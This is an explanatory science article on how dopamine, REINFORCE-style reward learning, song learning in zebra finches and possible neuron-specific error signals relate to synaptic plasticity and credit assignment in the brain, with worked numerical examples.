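If dopamine comes first, AC1 is not yet primed and makes little cAMP. PDE10A, an enzyme in the cell membrane, soon breaks that cAMP down. This happens especially fast in thin branches, which have a lot of membrane for their volume, and spines on these neurons grow only on branches thinner than 0.8 micrometres. In the cell body, dopamine alone was enough to activate PKA.

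Several manipulations support this account. Blocking PDE10A widened the window, so dopamine at 0 or 2 seconds also made spines grow. Blocking PP-1 made spines grow without any dopamine. Across the delays, growth followed PKA activity closely (rank correlation 0.94).

PKA became as active in neighbouring spines as in the one that received glutamate, and it became active even without glutamate, provided the neuron fired before the dopamine came. Only CaMKII activity was confined to the spine that received glutamate. The single trace e in the equations therefore seems to stand for at least two chemical processes, one that detects the timing across many branches and one that selects the synapse.

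### What a dip in dopamine does

All of this concerns D1 neurons, which broadly promote actions. D2 neurons tend to oppose actions, and they respond to dopamine in nearly the opposite way. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023), D2 receptors bind dopamine about a hundred times more tightly than D1 receptors. Background dopamine may therefore leave most D1 receptors empty, and so available to bind dopamine during a burst, while it already occupies many D2 receptors. A burst has little effect on those occupied receptors, but a dip empties some of them.

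D2 receptors suppress the production of cAMP, so a dip in dopamine lifts the suppression. Another chemical, adenosine, can then raise cAMP and activate PKA. The Tokyo laboratory tested this in 2020 by stimulating dopamine fibres in brain slices at a steady five times a second, then pausing. With adenosine receptors active, pauses as short as 0.4 seconds made recently active spines on D2 neurons grow. Bursts had no significant effect on these spines.

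*The critical balance between dopamine D2 receptor and RGS* (2021) uses a computer model and finds that, for such a short pause to be detected, background dopamine must strongly suppress cAMP production and the suppression must lift quickly. This works only if the number of D2 receptors is in balance with the proteins that switch their signal off.

In the simple equation, a negative M weakens the synapse. In these experiments, a dip instead strengthened a synapse on a different kind of neuron, which can affect behaviour in much the same way as weakening the first synapse. For example, if the tendency to press a bar is the drive from D1 neurons minus the drive from D2 neurons, it might start at 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. A burst that adds 0.2 to the D1 drive would raise the tendency from 0.6 to 0.8, and a dip that adds 0.2 to the D2 drive would lower it from 0.6 to 0.4.

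Behavioural experiments from the same laboratory suggest that one kind of learning extends a response to other cues and the other kind narrows it. Mice that learned that one tone meant a reward also licked when they heard other tones, and this broad learning depended on D1 receptors. When another tone then brought no reward, dopamine dipped and the mice learned to tell the tones apart. This required plasticity signals in the accumbens, including the adenosine receptors through which D2 neurons respond to a dip. But the mice did not need dips or D2 neurons to learn to ignore the original tone when it stopped bringing a reward, so dips are not the brain's general method of unlearning.

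There is also evidence that spines grow when animals learn to act for a reward. *Opposing roles for striatonigral and striatopallidal neurons in dorsolateral striatum* (2021) compared mice that had just earned 30 food pellets by pressing a lever with mice that got the pellets without pressing it. Spine heads on D1 neurons were larger in the mice that had pressed the lever.

### Finding the action that brought the dopamine

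An animal can do several things in the second or two that a trace lasts, so a reward can easily be credited to the wrong action. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, studied how mice narrow down which action brings the reward. Each mouse wandered around an empty box with a motion sensor on its head, and software sorted its movements into about 34 types of action. The researchers chose one type as the target, and whenever the mouse performed it, a laser activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for 0.6 seconds. This released dopamine in a pattern similar to the one that follows a taste of sugar.

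Behaviour changed after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At first the mice did more of the target action and similar actions, and less of very different ones. With further stimulation, the similar actions declined and the target came to dominate. The mice also repeated movements they had happened to make during the stimulation or up to 1.2 seconds before it, but not those they made afterwards. This asymmetry would be expected from the slice experiments.

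The early spread to similar actions also makes sense if those actions activate overlapping groups of striatal neurons, as earlier recordings suggest. A dopamine burst would then strengthen synapses that several actions share. The later narrowing is harder to explain. A similar action that brought no burst might cause a dip in dopamine and so strengthen synapses on D2 neurons, much as in the tone experiments. Tang and colleagues did not test this and did not settle on a mechanism.

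In a harder version, the laser came on only after the mouse had performed two particular actions in order, with any amount of time and any other movements in between. Fourteen of 15 mice learned this. Those that naturally performed the two actions far apart took longer, and they refined the later action first, as a temporal-difference learner would. Their performance tended to jump once the typical gap fell below two to four seconds, which suggests that the earlier action's trace had to last until the laser came on. Animals can learn about rewards that come some 20 seconds late, but Yagishita suggests that this takes days of training and depends on other regions, such as the hippocampus.

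When Tang and colleagues moved the stimulation to a quite different action, the mice switched to that action and performed the old one no more often than before training. Evidence from another task suggests that the synaptic changes behind the old action may not have reversed, although reversal would be the simplest explanation.

### Reading a learned rule from a slice of brain

In *Corticostriatal Plasticity Established by Initial Learning Persists after Behavioral Reversal*, Ghosh and Zador (2021) trained mice to go to one port after a cloud of low tones and to another after a cloud of high tones. The port for low tones was on the left for some mice and on the right for others. Fibres from the auditory cortex reach the striatum in order of pitch, with low tones towards the middle of the brain and high tones towards the side. If learning strengthens particular synapses, it should leave a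 spatial pattern.

The researchers made the cortical fibres sensitive to light before training. Afterwards they cut a slice from each mouse's left striatum, stimulated the fibres with light at many points and measured how strongly the striatal neurons responded. Responses grew stronger towards the high-tone side in all eight mice that had learned "low means left" (average slope +0.19) and weaker in all eight that had learned the opposite (average slope −0.19), so a single slice was enough to identify the rule a mouse had learned.

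The researchers then trained other mice on one rule, switched them to the opposite rule and continued until they were again choosing correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. In 12 of 14 mice, the synapses in the slice still matched the first rule, even though the mice were now following the second and had taken about as many sessions to learn it (12.5 against 12.9).

This is strong evidence that learning leaves a lasting record in the striatum, but it also shows that the record does not by itself determine what the animal does. The new rule may depend on synapses elsewhere, or on changes that this method would miss. The recordings combined the responses of D1 and D2 neurons, so a shift in the balance between them could reverse a choice without altering the total response. The region may also be atypical, because it lies in the tail of the striatum, where Greenstreet and colleagues found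 that dopamine signals errors in predicting actions rather than rewards.

Ghosh and Zador point out that keeping the old record could protect the animal from catastrophic forgetting, in which an artificial network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. If the first rule returned, the mouse might not have to learn it again from scratch. In optimisation terms, the result means that a change in what earns reward does not simply push the same parameters back the other way.

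### Different rules on different branches

*Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama, 2025) found that single neurons followed more than one rule for changing their synapses, whereas the three-factor rule treats all of a neuron's synapses alike. The researchers imaged individual synapses in the motor cortex while the mice learned a new behaviour. They compared two sets of branches on the same neurons: the apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the brain, and the basal dendrites, which spread out around the cell body.

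Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as the product f(x)g(y) predicts. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with nearby synapses. When the researchers prevented the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical synapses strengthened as usual.

One could keep the equation by defining y differently on each set of branches. Gerstner and colleagues already allow y to be the voltage at the synapse rather than the firing of the whole neuron, and activity at neighbouring synapses would raise that voltage. But the change matters for credit assignment. If a synapse leaves a trace only when its neuron fires, the trace is some evidence that the synapse contributed to what the animal did. An apical synapse can strengthen whether or not the neuron fired, so its strengthening has no such direct link to behaviour.

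Komiyama suggests in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that different parts of a neuron carry out separate computations in parallel. The team does not yet know how this benefits a neuron, though some theories propose that apical branches receive teaching signals. The team studied neurons in the cortex, so it is not yet known whether the branches of striatal neurons, where the evidence for dopamine's role is strongest, also differ in this way.

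## Can one broadcast signal improve millions of synapses?

Under the three-factor rule, a dopamine burst strengthens every synapse that carries a trace, including many that did not contribute to the reward. In 1992 the computer scientist Ronald Williams proved that a rule of this form follows the gradient of expected reward on average, so it can still improve behaviour. But the irrelevant changes cancel out only over many attempts, and the number of attempts needed grows with the number of neurons that share the signal.

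### The REINFORCE rule

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) considers networks whose neurons behave partly at random. On each trial, a neuron fires (y = 1) with probability p or stays silent (y = 0). The activities of its inputs, x, and the strengths of its synapses, w, determine p. After the trial, every neuron receives the same numerical reward, r.

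The objective is the average reward. Let R₁ be the average reward on trials when the neuron fires, and R₀ the average when it stays silent. Then the objective is

J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀

Changing one of the neuron's synapses changes how often the neuron fires, but not what follows when it does, so R₁ and R₀ stay the same. The gradient for that synapse is therefore R₁ − R₀ times the rate at which p changes with w. In Williams's standard example, p rises with the total input along an S-shaped curve called the logistic function, and the rate is p(1 − p)x. This gives

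gradient = p(1 − p)x(R₁ − R₀)

A single trial can't reveal this quantity, because the neuron either fires or doesn't, and only one of the two rewards arrives. Williams's rule, which he named REINFORCE, uses a rough estimate from each trial instead:

estimate = r(y − p)x

The neuron fires with probability p, and the estimate then averages R₁(1 − p)x. It stays silent with probability 1 − p, and the estimate then averages −R₀px. The probability-weighted sum of these two averages is p(1 − p)x(R₁ − R₀), which equals the gradient. The same argument works for every synapse. If each one changes by a small multiple of its own estimate, the whole network moves, on average, in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Williams points out that this happens even though the network neither computes the gradient nor stores the information needed to compute it.

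The three factors are the activity before the synapse, x, the activity after it, which enters as y − p, and the signal that all synapses share, r. In the notation of the three-factor rule, the trace e is (y − p)x and M is r. Williams called (y − p)x the "characteristic eligibility" and showed that the rule can also handle a reward that comes only at the end of an episode. Each synapse adds up (y − p)x over the whole episode and multiplies the total by the reward. The average weight change is still correct, but this version is especially slow because every moment gets equal credit, a problem that a fading trace limits.

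Bredenberg and Savin describe a growing body of theory matching REINFORCE to plasticity that depends on reward and the activity of both neurons at a synapse. They add that much experimental work remains.

### Why an error teaches better than a reward

Take a neuron with one input of activity 1 and a firing probability of 0.5. It earns a reward of 1 if it fires and nothing if it doesn't. R₁ is 1 and R₀ is 0, so the true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25. On any one trial, the estimate depends on what the neuron did:

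| What the neuron does | Reward | Estimate from the raw reward | Estimate after subtracting 0.5 from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the raw reward, the neuron learns too much from the half of trials in which it fires and nothing from the half in which it stays silent. Subtracting the expected reward, 0.5, makes the estimate from each half exactly right. The silent trials now contribute because their reward of 0 is worse than expected, which counts against staying silent.

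Engineers call the subtracted number a baseline, and the rule with a baseline b is

Δw = α(r − b)(y − p)x

The baseline doesn't change the average estimate, because y − p averages zero and so does any constant multiple of it. The baseline only has to be independent of what the neuron did on the current trial. It helps more when all the rewards are large. If firing earned 11 and silence earned 10, the estimates without a baseline would be 5.5 and −5. Their average would still equal the gradient, 0.25, but each trial would push the synapse up or down by about twenty times that amount. Williams notes that without a baseline, a neuron whose rewards are always positive follows a kind of biased random walk and may settle on the worse option. With a baseline between the two rewards, every step goes in the right direction.

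A natural choice for b is a running average of recent rewards, which makes r − b a reward prediction error. These errors correct predictions and also make policy updates much less noisy. The best baseline differs slightly from the expected reward, but it gave only slightly faster learning in simulations by Peter Dayan, a co-author of the 1997 article on dopamine.

When rewards come late, the temporal-difference error can replace r − b. One set of synapses then uses this error to learn values, and another uses it to learn the policy. This arrangement, called the actor–critic, is a common model of the basal ganglia.

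A good prediction error also reduces what the neuron has to compute. The factor y − p compares what the neuron did with how often it usually fires, and it is unclear whether real synapses have access to this comparison. If b equals the average reward, using y alone gives the same average change. In the example, firing would give 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and silence would give −0.5 × 0 = 0, which again average 0.25. But if the baseline is off, learning with y alone drifts in the wrong direction, while learning with y − p only becomes noisier.

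Following the gradient on average does not guarantee a good result. Williams had no general proof that the rule converges. In simulations it tended to stop at the nearest local peak, where every small change makes performance worse, although a better solution exists further away. He also described the rule as generally very slow, even when it succeeds.

### What the other neurons add

Learning was easy for the single neuron because nothing else affected its reward. Suppose instead that 100 such neurons share a reward equal to the number of them that fire. The expected reward is 50, and the gradient for each neuron's synapse is still 0.25. On a typical trial, though, the other 99 neurons push the reward about 5 above or below 50 by chance. Each neuron multiplies this deviation by plus or minus 0.5, which adds noise of about 2.5 to an estimate whose correct value is 0.25.

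Averaging over 100 trials reduces the noise tenfold, to about the size of the gradient. With 10,000 neurons, the noise on each trial is about 25, and it takes 10,000 trials to reduce it to the same level. The number of trials needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of neurons, even though all the neurons learn from the same trials. REINFORCE estimates each neuron's contribution by correlating that neuron's random variations with the reward, without using information about how the neurons connect.

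Raman and O'Leary describe the same difficulty geometrically. If a circuit randomly changes all its synapses, then keeps or reverses the change depending on the result, the final change always points at least slightly in a useful direction. But its alignment with the gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of synapses. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, their formula gives about 0.08 for 100 synapses and 0.0008 for a million. The rest of the change is random, and random changes to a partly trained circuit usually make it worse.

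### Nudging synapses or nudging neurons

Perturbation learning methods try random changes and keep what works. In weight perturbation, every synapse varies slightly at random. Each synapse keeps its change if the outcome is better than it would have been without the variation, and moves the opposite way if the outcome is worse. In node perturbation, the neurons' outputs vary at random instead. If an attempt goes well, each neuron adjusts its active synapses so that it will respond more as it did on that attempt. Node perturbation is a form of REINFORCE in which the random part of a neuron's output can take any value rather than just 0 or 1.

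There are far fewer neurons than synapses, so node perturbation has fewer variations to sort out. In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung worked out how much this helps when a single layer of connections from N inputs to M outputs learns to copy a second network of the same shape. The squared error shrinks by a constant fraction per example, and they calculated the largest fraction each method allows. Node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor of M, and weight perturbation is slower than node perturbation by a factor of N.

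The table applies their formulas to a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million synapses. It assumes one attempt a second and Zador's figure of ten million seconds a year for learning.

| Method | Attempts before the error falls to 37 per cent | With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | N | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Node perturbation | N × M | 1 million | about five weeks |
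| Weight perturbation | N² × M | 1 billion | 100 years |

These are the best speeds each method can reach. If all three use a learning rate small enough for weight perturbation, they improve at the same pace, because the irrelevant parts of the changes stay small and cancel out. At that rate, gradient descent loses its advantage, which is that it can take far larger steps. Werfel and colleagues also simulated a small network with two layers of connections. As they raised the learning rate, weight perturbation broke down first, then node perturbation.

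The formulas describe something close to a worst case, in which every direction of change matters equally. Many real tasks are simpler than the circuits that perform them. If the same 1,000 inputs drove only ten outputs, node perturbation would need 10,000 attempts, or less than three hours. Werfel and colleagues point out that the method can rival gradient descent even in a very large network if there are few output units. The difficulty depends on how many independent variations affect the reward, so a single broadcast signal may be enough to learn a skill that depends on a few dozen of them.

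### How a zebra finch practises its song

Birdsong is such a skill and provides the best natural evidence so far. A young male zebra finch usually memorises an adult tutor's song by about 35 days of age, then practises until its own version settles at around 90 days. According to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*, the practice takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of attempts, with no coaching or reward. Area X, a part of the bird's basal ganglia that specialises in song, receives dopamine fibres from the ventral tegmental area.

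Experimenters had already distorted the syllables adult finches sang by playing noise over them. Dopamine in Area X fell after distorted syllables and rose when a syllable that was often distorted was left undistorted. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, asked whether dopamine responds the same way during ordinary practice. They recorded dopamine in Area X of six young males between days 61 and 100, using a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it. Software identified 25 syllables and described each rendition with 124 acoustic measurements.

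The team took each bird's own adult version of a syllable as the goal. They compared how close each rendition came to that goal with the average for the previous 11. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions in 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth in all 25, about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. Between these extremes, the response increased gradually with quality. Loudness did not explain these differences in dopamine.

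The comparison with recent renditions matters because they would provide the baseline in REINFORCE. A bird can't find out what difference a random variation made by singing the same syllable again without it, but it can compare the result with its usual standard. If dopamine depended only on the distance from the goal, earlier renditions would not affect it. Kasdin and colleagues found that good recent renditions lowered the dopamine response to the current one, and a model that included this history fitted better than one without it in 22 syllables.

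Current and past quality together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in dopamine from one rendition to the next. If the remaining 99 per cent were all noise in the teaching signal, a rule like REINFORCE would need roughly a hundred times as much practice as with a clean signal. But some of the unexplained variation must come from the recording, and some from a measure of quality that may not match the bird's own evaluation.

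### Whether dopamine changes the song

If dopamine reinforces what the bird has just sung, the song should drift towards renditions that were followed by high dopamine. To test this, Kasdin and colleagues found the direction of acoustic change associated with higher dopamine in each block of 150 renditions. Over the next 600 renditions on the same day, the song moved in that direction more than expected by chance. This shift was 15 per cent as large as the shift towards the adult song over the same period.

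A song that was already improving for other reasons could produce this result, because later renditions would be better, and dopamine is higher during better renditions. The team therefore looked at points where the song changed direction sharply. At these points, dopamine correlated with the song's next direction but not with its previous one. This makes a causal role for dopamine more plausible, but Kasdin and colleagues say that proof would require raising or lowering dopamine after chosen syllables in young birds.

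When researchers stimulated dopamine fibres in Area X of adult songbirds after high-pitched renditions of a syllable, the birds began to sing it at a higher pitch. The review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that removing dopamine from Area X in juveniles during the learning period impairs their imitation of the tutor.

Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026), in *A synaptic locus of song learning*, traced the first changes to a set of synapses between the bird's equivalent of the cortex and its basal ganglia. When they briefly silenced these synapses, the song went back to a less mature version. The new changes took hours to consolidate in circuits further along. Boosting the activity of the receiving neurons in the basal ganglia sped up learning, but the song could end up a worse copy of the tutor's. The Duke team attributes this to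 a trade-off between exploration and precision. One would also expect this if a noisy learning rule took larger steps.

Dopamine in Area X rises whenever the bird sings, so Kasdin and colleagues had to subtract this average rise to see the effect of song quality. In adults, *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* reports a peak at the start of each motif, the sequence of syllables that the bird repeats. These additions act like a shift in the baseline, so a rule with the factor y − p would still work, but a rule with plain y would strengthen whatever the neurons were doing at the start of each motif.

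### Where the bird's evaluation comes from

The reward r in Williams's equations comes from outside the network. But the finch gets no food for singing well, so its own brain has to evaluate the song. *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers think performing skills like this is reinforcing in itself. The standard for a good song can't be entirely innate, though, since the young bird copies whichever tutor it heard.

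*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one circuit both stores the tutor's song and detects mistakes. In the model, an auditory area receives sound along with timing signals from the area that later drives singing. While the young bird listens to its tutor, synapses change until the circuit's own signals cancel the sound of the tutor's song. When the bird later sings, the circuit cancels sounds that match the memory, and any remaining activity marks an error.

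The researchers tested variants of the model against recordings from an auditory area in adult finches, made while noise covered half the renditions of a syllable and again after the birds were deafened. The variant in which the cancellation develops through inhibitory neurons matched the recordings best. The errors from this circuit could train a simple artificial learner to copy recordings of real songs. Nobody has yet observed a young bird's brain building such a signal. If the model is right, the song system first learns its evaluation and then uses it to train the policy.

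The model's error signal is spread over many neurons and contains details about what went wrong. A single dopamine level would convey only how wrong the song was. The recordings from Area X can't show whether the details are lost, because the method averages over all the dopamine fibres near the probe.

### How large a problem fits into a lifetime

A finch brain has billions of synapses, and 100,000 attempts would be far too few for a broadcast signal to tune them all, but learning a song requires much less. In Kasdin and colleagues' analysis, 23 acoustic dimensions captured more than three quarters of the variation in a syllable. If, as a rough guess, 1,000 inputs control 23 independent features of a syllable, then by the formula for node perturbation the error would fall to 37 per cent of its previous value every 23,000 renditions. After 100,000 renditions, it would be a little over 1 per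 cent of its original value.

A more realistic simulation in *Model of birdsong learning based on gradient estimation by dynamic perturbation* (Fiete, Fee and Seung, 2007) supports the same conclusion. Its model of the song circuit learned in a reasonable time from a reinforcement signal that was late, imprecise in time and limited to two values, and changing the number of neurons made little difference. The real circuit also has a separate forebrain area that makes the young bird's song more variable. According to Raman and O'Leary, later studies of the circuit's wiring confirmed specific anatomical predictions of the node-perturbation theory of song.

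A young finch's song often gets worse overnight and recovers during the day, and birds with larger overnight losses tend to become better imitators. Steady progress up a gradient would not produce this pattern, but the overnight losses might help a bird escape a local peak.

By the same arithmetic, broadcast reward alone could not train a whole human brain. For 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, the node-perturbation formula gives 100 trillion attempts for the first large fall in error, which would take ten million years at ten million attempts a year. The formula was not made for a brain with many layers and regions, and many of those neurons are irrelevant to any given task, but no plausible correction brings the figure down to one lifetime.

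A person who practised one skill for a thousand hours at one attempt a second would make 3.6 million attempts. With 1,000 inputs, the formula would allow about 1,200 independent outputs if practice is to reduce the error to 5 per cent. That is more than enough for a tennis serve and for most choices between actions, particularly if other kinds of learning have already reduced the scene to a manageable set of inputs. It is far too few for learning to see or understand speech, which involve vastly more neurons. Faster learning on that scale would need signals that carry more information than a single number, for example by differing from one neuron to the next.

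## Do individual neurons receive their own error signals?

When every neuron receives the same reward signal, learning slows as the number of neurons grows. Artificial networks avoid this because backpropagation, the standard method for training them, calculates a separate error for each neuron. Many scientists have long thought a brain could not do the same, partly because of a sceptical 1989 article by Francis Crick. Theorists have since proposed several ways a brain might approximate backpropagation. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported signals in the mouse cortex that differ between neurons in roughly the way backpropagation requires.

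### How backpropagation works

Suppose an input neuron with an activity of 1 connects to two neurons, A and B, which both connect to an output neuron. The synapses onto A and B each have a strength of 1, so both neurons have an activity of 1. A excites the output neuron with a strength of 2 and B inhibits it with a strength of −1, which makes the output 2 − 1 = 1. If the correct output is 2, the output is too low by 1, and the loss, which is the square of this difference, is also 1.

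The two synapses onto the output neuron are easy to correct. As in the bar-pressing example, each changes in proportion to the miss and to the activity of the neuron that sends it input. The synapses onto A and B are harder to correct, because A and B have no target activity. But raising A's activity by 1 would raise the output by 2, while raising B's by 1 would lower the output by 1. Backpropagation therefore gives A and B each an error equal to the miss times the strength of that neuron's connection to the output.

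| Neuron | Connection to the output | Error | Input synapse after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 |
| B | −1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9 |

With the same step size, the weights of the synapses onto the output neuron become 2.1 and −0.9. The output rises to 1.71 and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.08.

In a network with more layers, the calculation continues backwards. A neuron's error is the sum of the errors of the neurons it connects to, each multiplied by the strength of that connection. In most networks, this sum is also multiplied by how strongly the neuron responds to a small change in its input. One backward pass gives every neuron its error and takes about as much computation as running the network forwards.

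The output in this example was too low, but A and B had to change in opposite directions. A broadcast signal would have given both the same number.

### Why it seemed impossible in a brain

The most common objection is that return connections may not have the right strengths. A's error should be the miss multiplied by 2, the strength of A's forward synapse. But synapses carry signals in one direction, so the error would have to return through a separate synapse, which has no obvious way to acquire the same strength. *A Computational Framework of Cortical Microcircuits Approximates Sign-concordant Random Backpropagation* (2022) calls this the weight transport problem. Many neurons may also lack a return connection.

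Timing is another difficulty. An artificial network runs forwards, stops, then runs backwards. *Error Forward-Propagation* (2018) points out that it has to store each layer's activity until the error comes back. An animal keeps seeing and moving in the meantime, so new activity would overwrite the old.

Errors can also be negative, as B's was. Dopamine neurons signal negative errors by firing less, but many cortical neurons already fire too rarely for their rate to drop much. Each neuron would also have to carry both its activity and its error without mixing them up.

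### Four ways around the objections

The return connections may not need the right strengths. In a method called feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed, random connections. If these had strengths of 1 and 0.5 in the example, A and B would receive errors of 1 and 0.5, so B would change in the wrong direction. The first step would still cut the loss from 1 to 0.40, because the correct changes outweigh the wrong one. With more training, the random feedback shapes the activity of neurons like A and B, and their activity shapes the forward synapses, which gradually come to agree with the feedback. *Error Forward-Propagation* notes that feedback can work well even if it matches only the sign of the forward connection. Matching signs would still constrain a brain, since all the synapses that a neuron makes generally have the same sign.

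Another proposal keeps activity and errors in different parts of the neuron. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive much of their sensory input near the cell body and much of their feedback on the apical dendrites. If errors arrive on the apical dendrites, the neuron can keep responding to its input while it receives them, without a separate backward phase. A negative error could make the dendrite less active than usual. *Learning efficient backprojections across cortical hierarchies in real time* (2022) models such circuits with feedback connections that also learn, which brought the errors closer to those of backpropagation than random feedback does. *From brains to AI*, an article from the European research infrastructure EBRAINS, describes a related theory for patterns that unfold over time, such as speech. The feedback might also carry a target, meaning the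 activity that the neuron should have had, instead of an error. De Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*.

The error could also be a change in the neuron's activity over time. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, proposes that the cortex predicts what is about to happen and then registers what does happen, in a cycle of about a fifth of a second. Because many cortical connections run both ways, a surprising outcome changes activity throughout the network. In the example, the output neuron would go from 1 to 2, and its feedback would raise A's activity and lower B's. The change in each neuron's activity then approximates its error, and no neuron has to fire at a negative rate. O'Reilly locates the source of the two phases in the pulvinar, part of the thalamus,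 a relay station deep in the brain. The pulvinar receives many weak inputs from higher areas, which could supply the prediction, and a few very strong, bursting inputs from lower areas, which could supply the outcome.

Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, argue that many kinds of wiring could give neurons their own error signals. In their theory, each neuron receives its ordinary input and, at another time or place, a second signal influenced by the error. A synapse that carries one signal changes according to its own activity and the neuron's response to the other signal, and it also decays slightly. If the synapses for the second signal stabilise, the neuron's response to that signal comes to follow the gradient, though possibly with the wrong sign. Learning then works if the sign is the same throughout the network and an error source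 sets it correctly. Feedback alignment is a special case, as is a 1994 method by John Kolen and Jordan Pollack, in which learning changes a forward synapse and its return synapse by the same amount and both decay. If the two synapses start at strengths of 2 and 0.5 and decay by 1 per cent per step, the difference between them shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.07 after 300 steps, regardless of the changes from learning.

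The evidence for this last theory comes from proofs and simulations. In 100 randomly wired networks, all the layers had the same sign after training, although many had started with different ones. In another simulation, circuits of four neurons evolved over 200 generations, and the share of neurons that learned from two signals rose from about 50 to 90 per cent. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn little from anatomy about how a brain computes gradients, because so many circuits can compute them. If they are right, researchers have to look at signals and synapses during learning.

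### Synapses that respond to change

O'Reilly's theory makes an unusual prediction about synapses. If x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, the strength of the synapse between them should change by

Δw = x₂y₂ − x₁y₁

where 1 marks the prediction and 2 the outcome. The formula stays the same if x and y trade places, so a forward synapse and its return synapse should change equally, which also helps with the weight transport problem. By contrast, a standard Hebbian rule, which strengthens synapses between neurons that are active together, depends on the total amount of joint activity.

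Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). They stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses a second and injected a matching low or high current into the receiving neuron. After a tenth of a second, they either switched both to the other level or left them unchanged, then continued for another tenth. They repeated the pattern ten times and measured the synapses about half an hour later. The predictions below count low activity as 1 and high activity as 2.

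| Activity | Predicted change | Strength compared with before | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1.42 | 12 |
| High, then low | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0.73 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 1.12 | 12 |
| High throughout | 0 | 1.09 | 11 |

The steady high pattern had the most activity but produced no significant change. The rising and falling patterns had equal amounts of activity but opposite effects.

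O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes compete to determine whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. CaMKII, which strengthens synapses, would respond quickly to calcium, while DAPK1 would respond more slowly and weaken them. The theory depends on this difference in speed, which is still a hypothesis. The slices also came from the hippocampus, not the neocortex (the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex). Because the experimenters imposed the changes in activity, the experiment does not show whether such changes represent errors in a learning animal.

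He concludes that only this theory sufficiently accounts for cortical learning, a conclusion he calls "deliberately provocative". One of his reasons is that theories with dedicated error neurons need strictly separate pathways for predictions, outcomes and errors, which he considers unlikely in tissue as interconnected as the cortex. However, the visual neurons that respond when a virtual scene suddenly stops do behave like dedicated error neurons.

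### A task in which the experimenters knew the answer

To recognise a neuron-specific error signal, an experimenter has to know which neurons should become more active and which less. Nobody knows this for a natural skill such as playing the piano, so Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) decided it themselves in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. Their preprint describes six mice that learned to control a display with a few neurons. The study was published in *Nature* in February 2026.

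In each mouse, the experimenters chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, and randomly divided them into two equal groups. Activity in one group, called P+, rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other, P−, rotated it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. The error at any moment was the pattern's distance from the target angle, and the experimenters knew how each chosen neuron affected it.

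The researchers set the target so that the neurons' ordinary fluctuations would reach it in about half of the trials. Success averaged 63 per cent over the first eight days and 80 per cent over the next six. The mice mainly learned to quieten the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

The team filmed each neuron through a microscope at two depths, near the cell body and high on the trunk of the apical dendrite, using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. Activity nearly always appeared at both depths, but its relative size varied. For each neuron, they predicted the size of a dendritic event from the size of the cell-body event, then measured how far each dendritic event was above or below that prediction. The excess should reflect extra input to the upper dendrites. As expected, it shrank under anaesthesia and when the team activated inhibitory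 cells that target those dendrites.

This dendritic excess contained some information about the task.

| What a simple classifier had to predict | From what | Correct | With shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a dendritic event was larger or smaller than expected | Surrounding neurons in the two seconds before | 61% | 50% |
| Whether the mouse had just succeeded | Dendritic excess in the two seconds after | 63% | 52% |
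| Whether the mouse was about to succeed | Dendritic excess in the two seconds before | 57% | 49% |

These accuracies are statistically well above chance but not high. The 61 per cent figure applies only to the 82 of 466 neurons in which the classifier's confidence reliably tracked the size of the excess.

The main result is that P+ dendrites were relatively more active when the error was shrinking and P− dendrites when it was growing, as A and B in the example would require. If all neurons received one shared error signal, both groups should have reacted alike as the pattern moved towards or away from the target. All six mice showed this difference. It remained when the researchers considered only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations, so it was not simply a by-product of the neurons' own firing.

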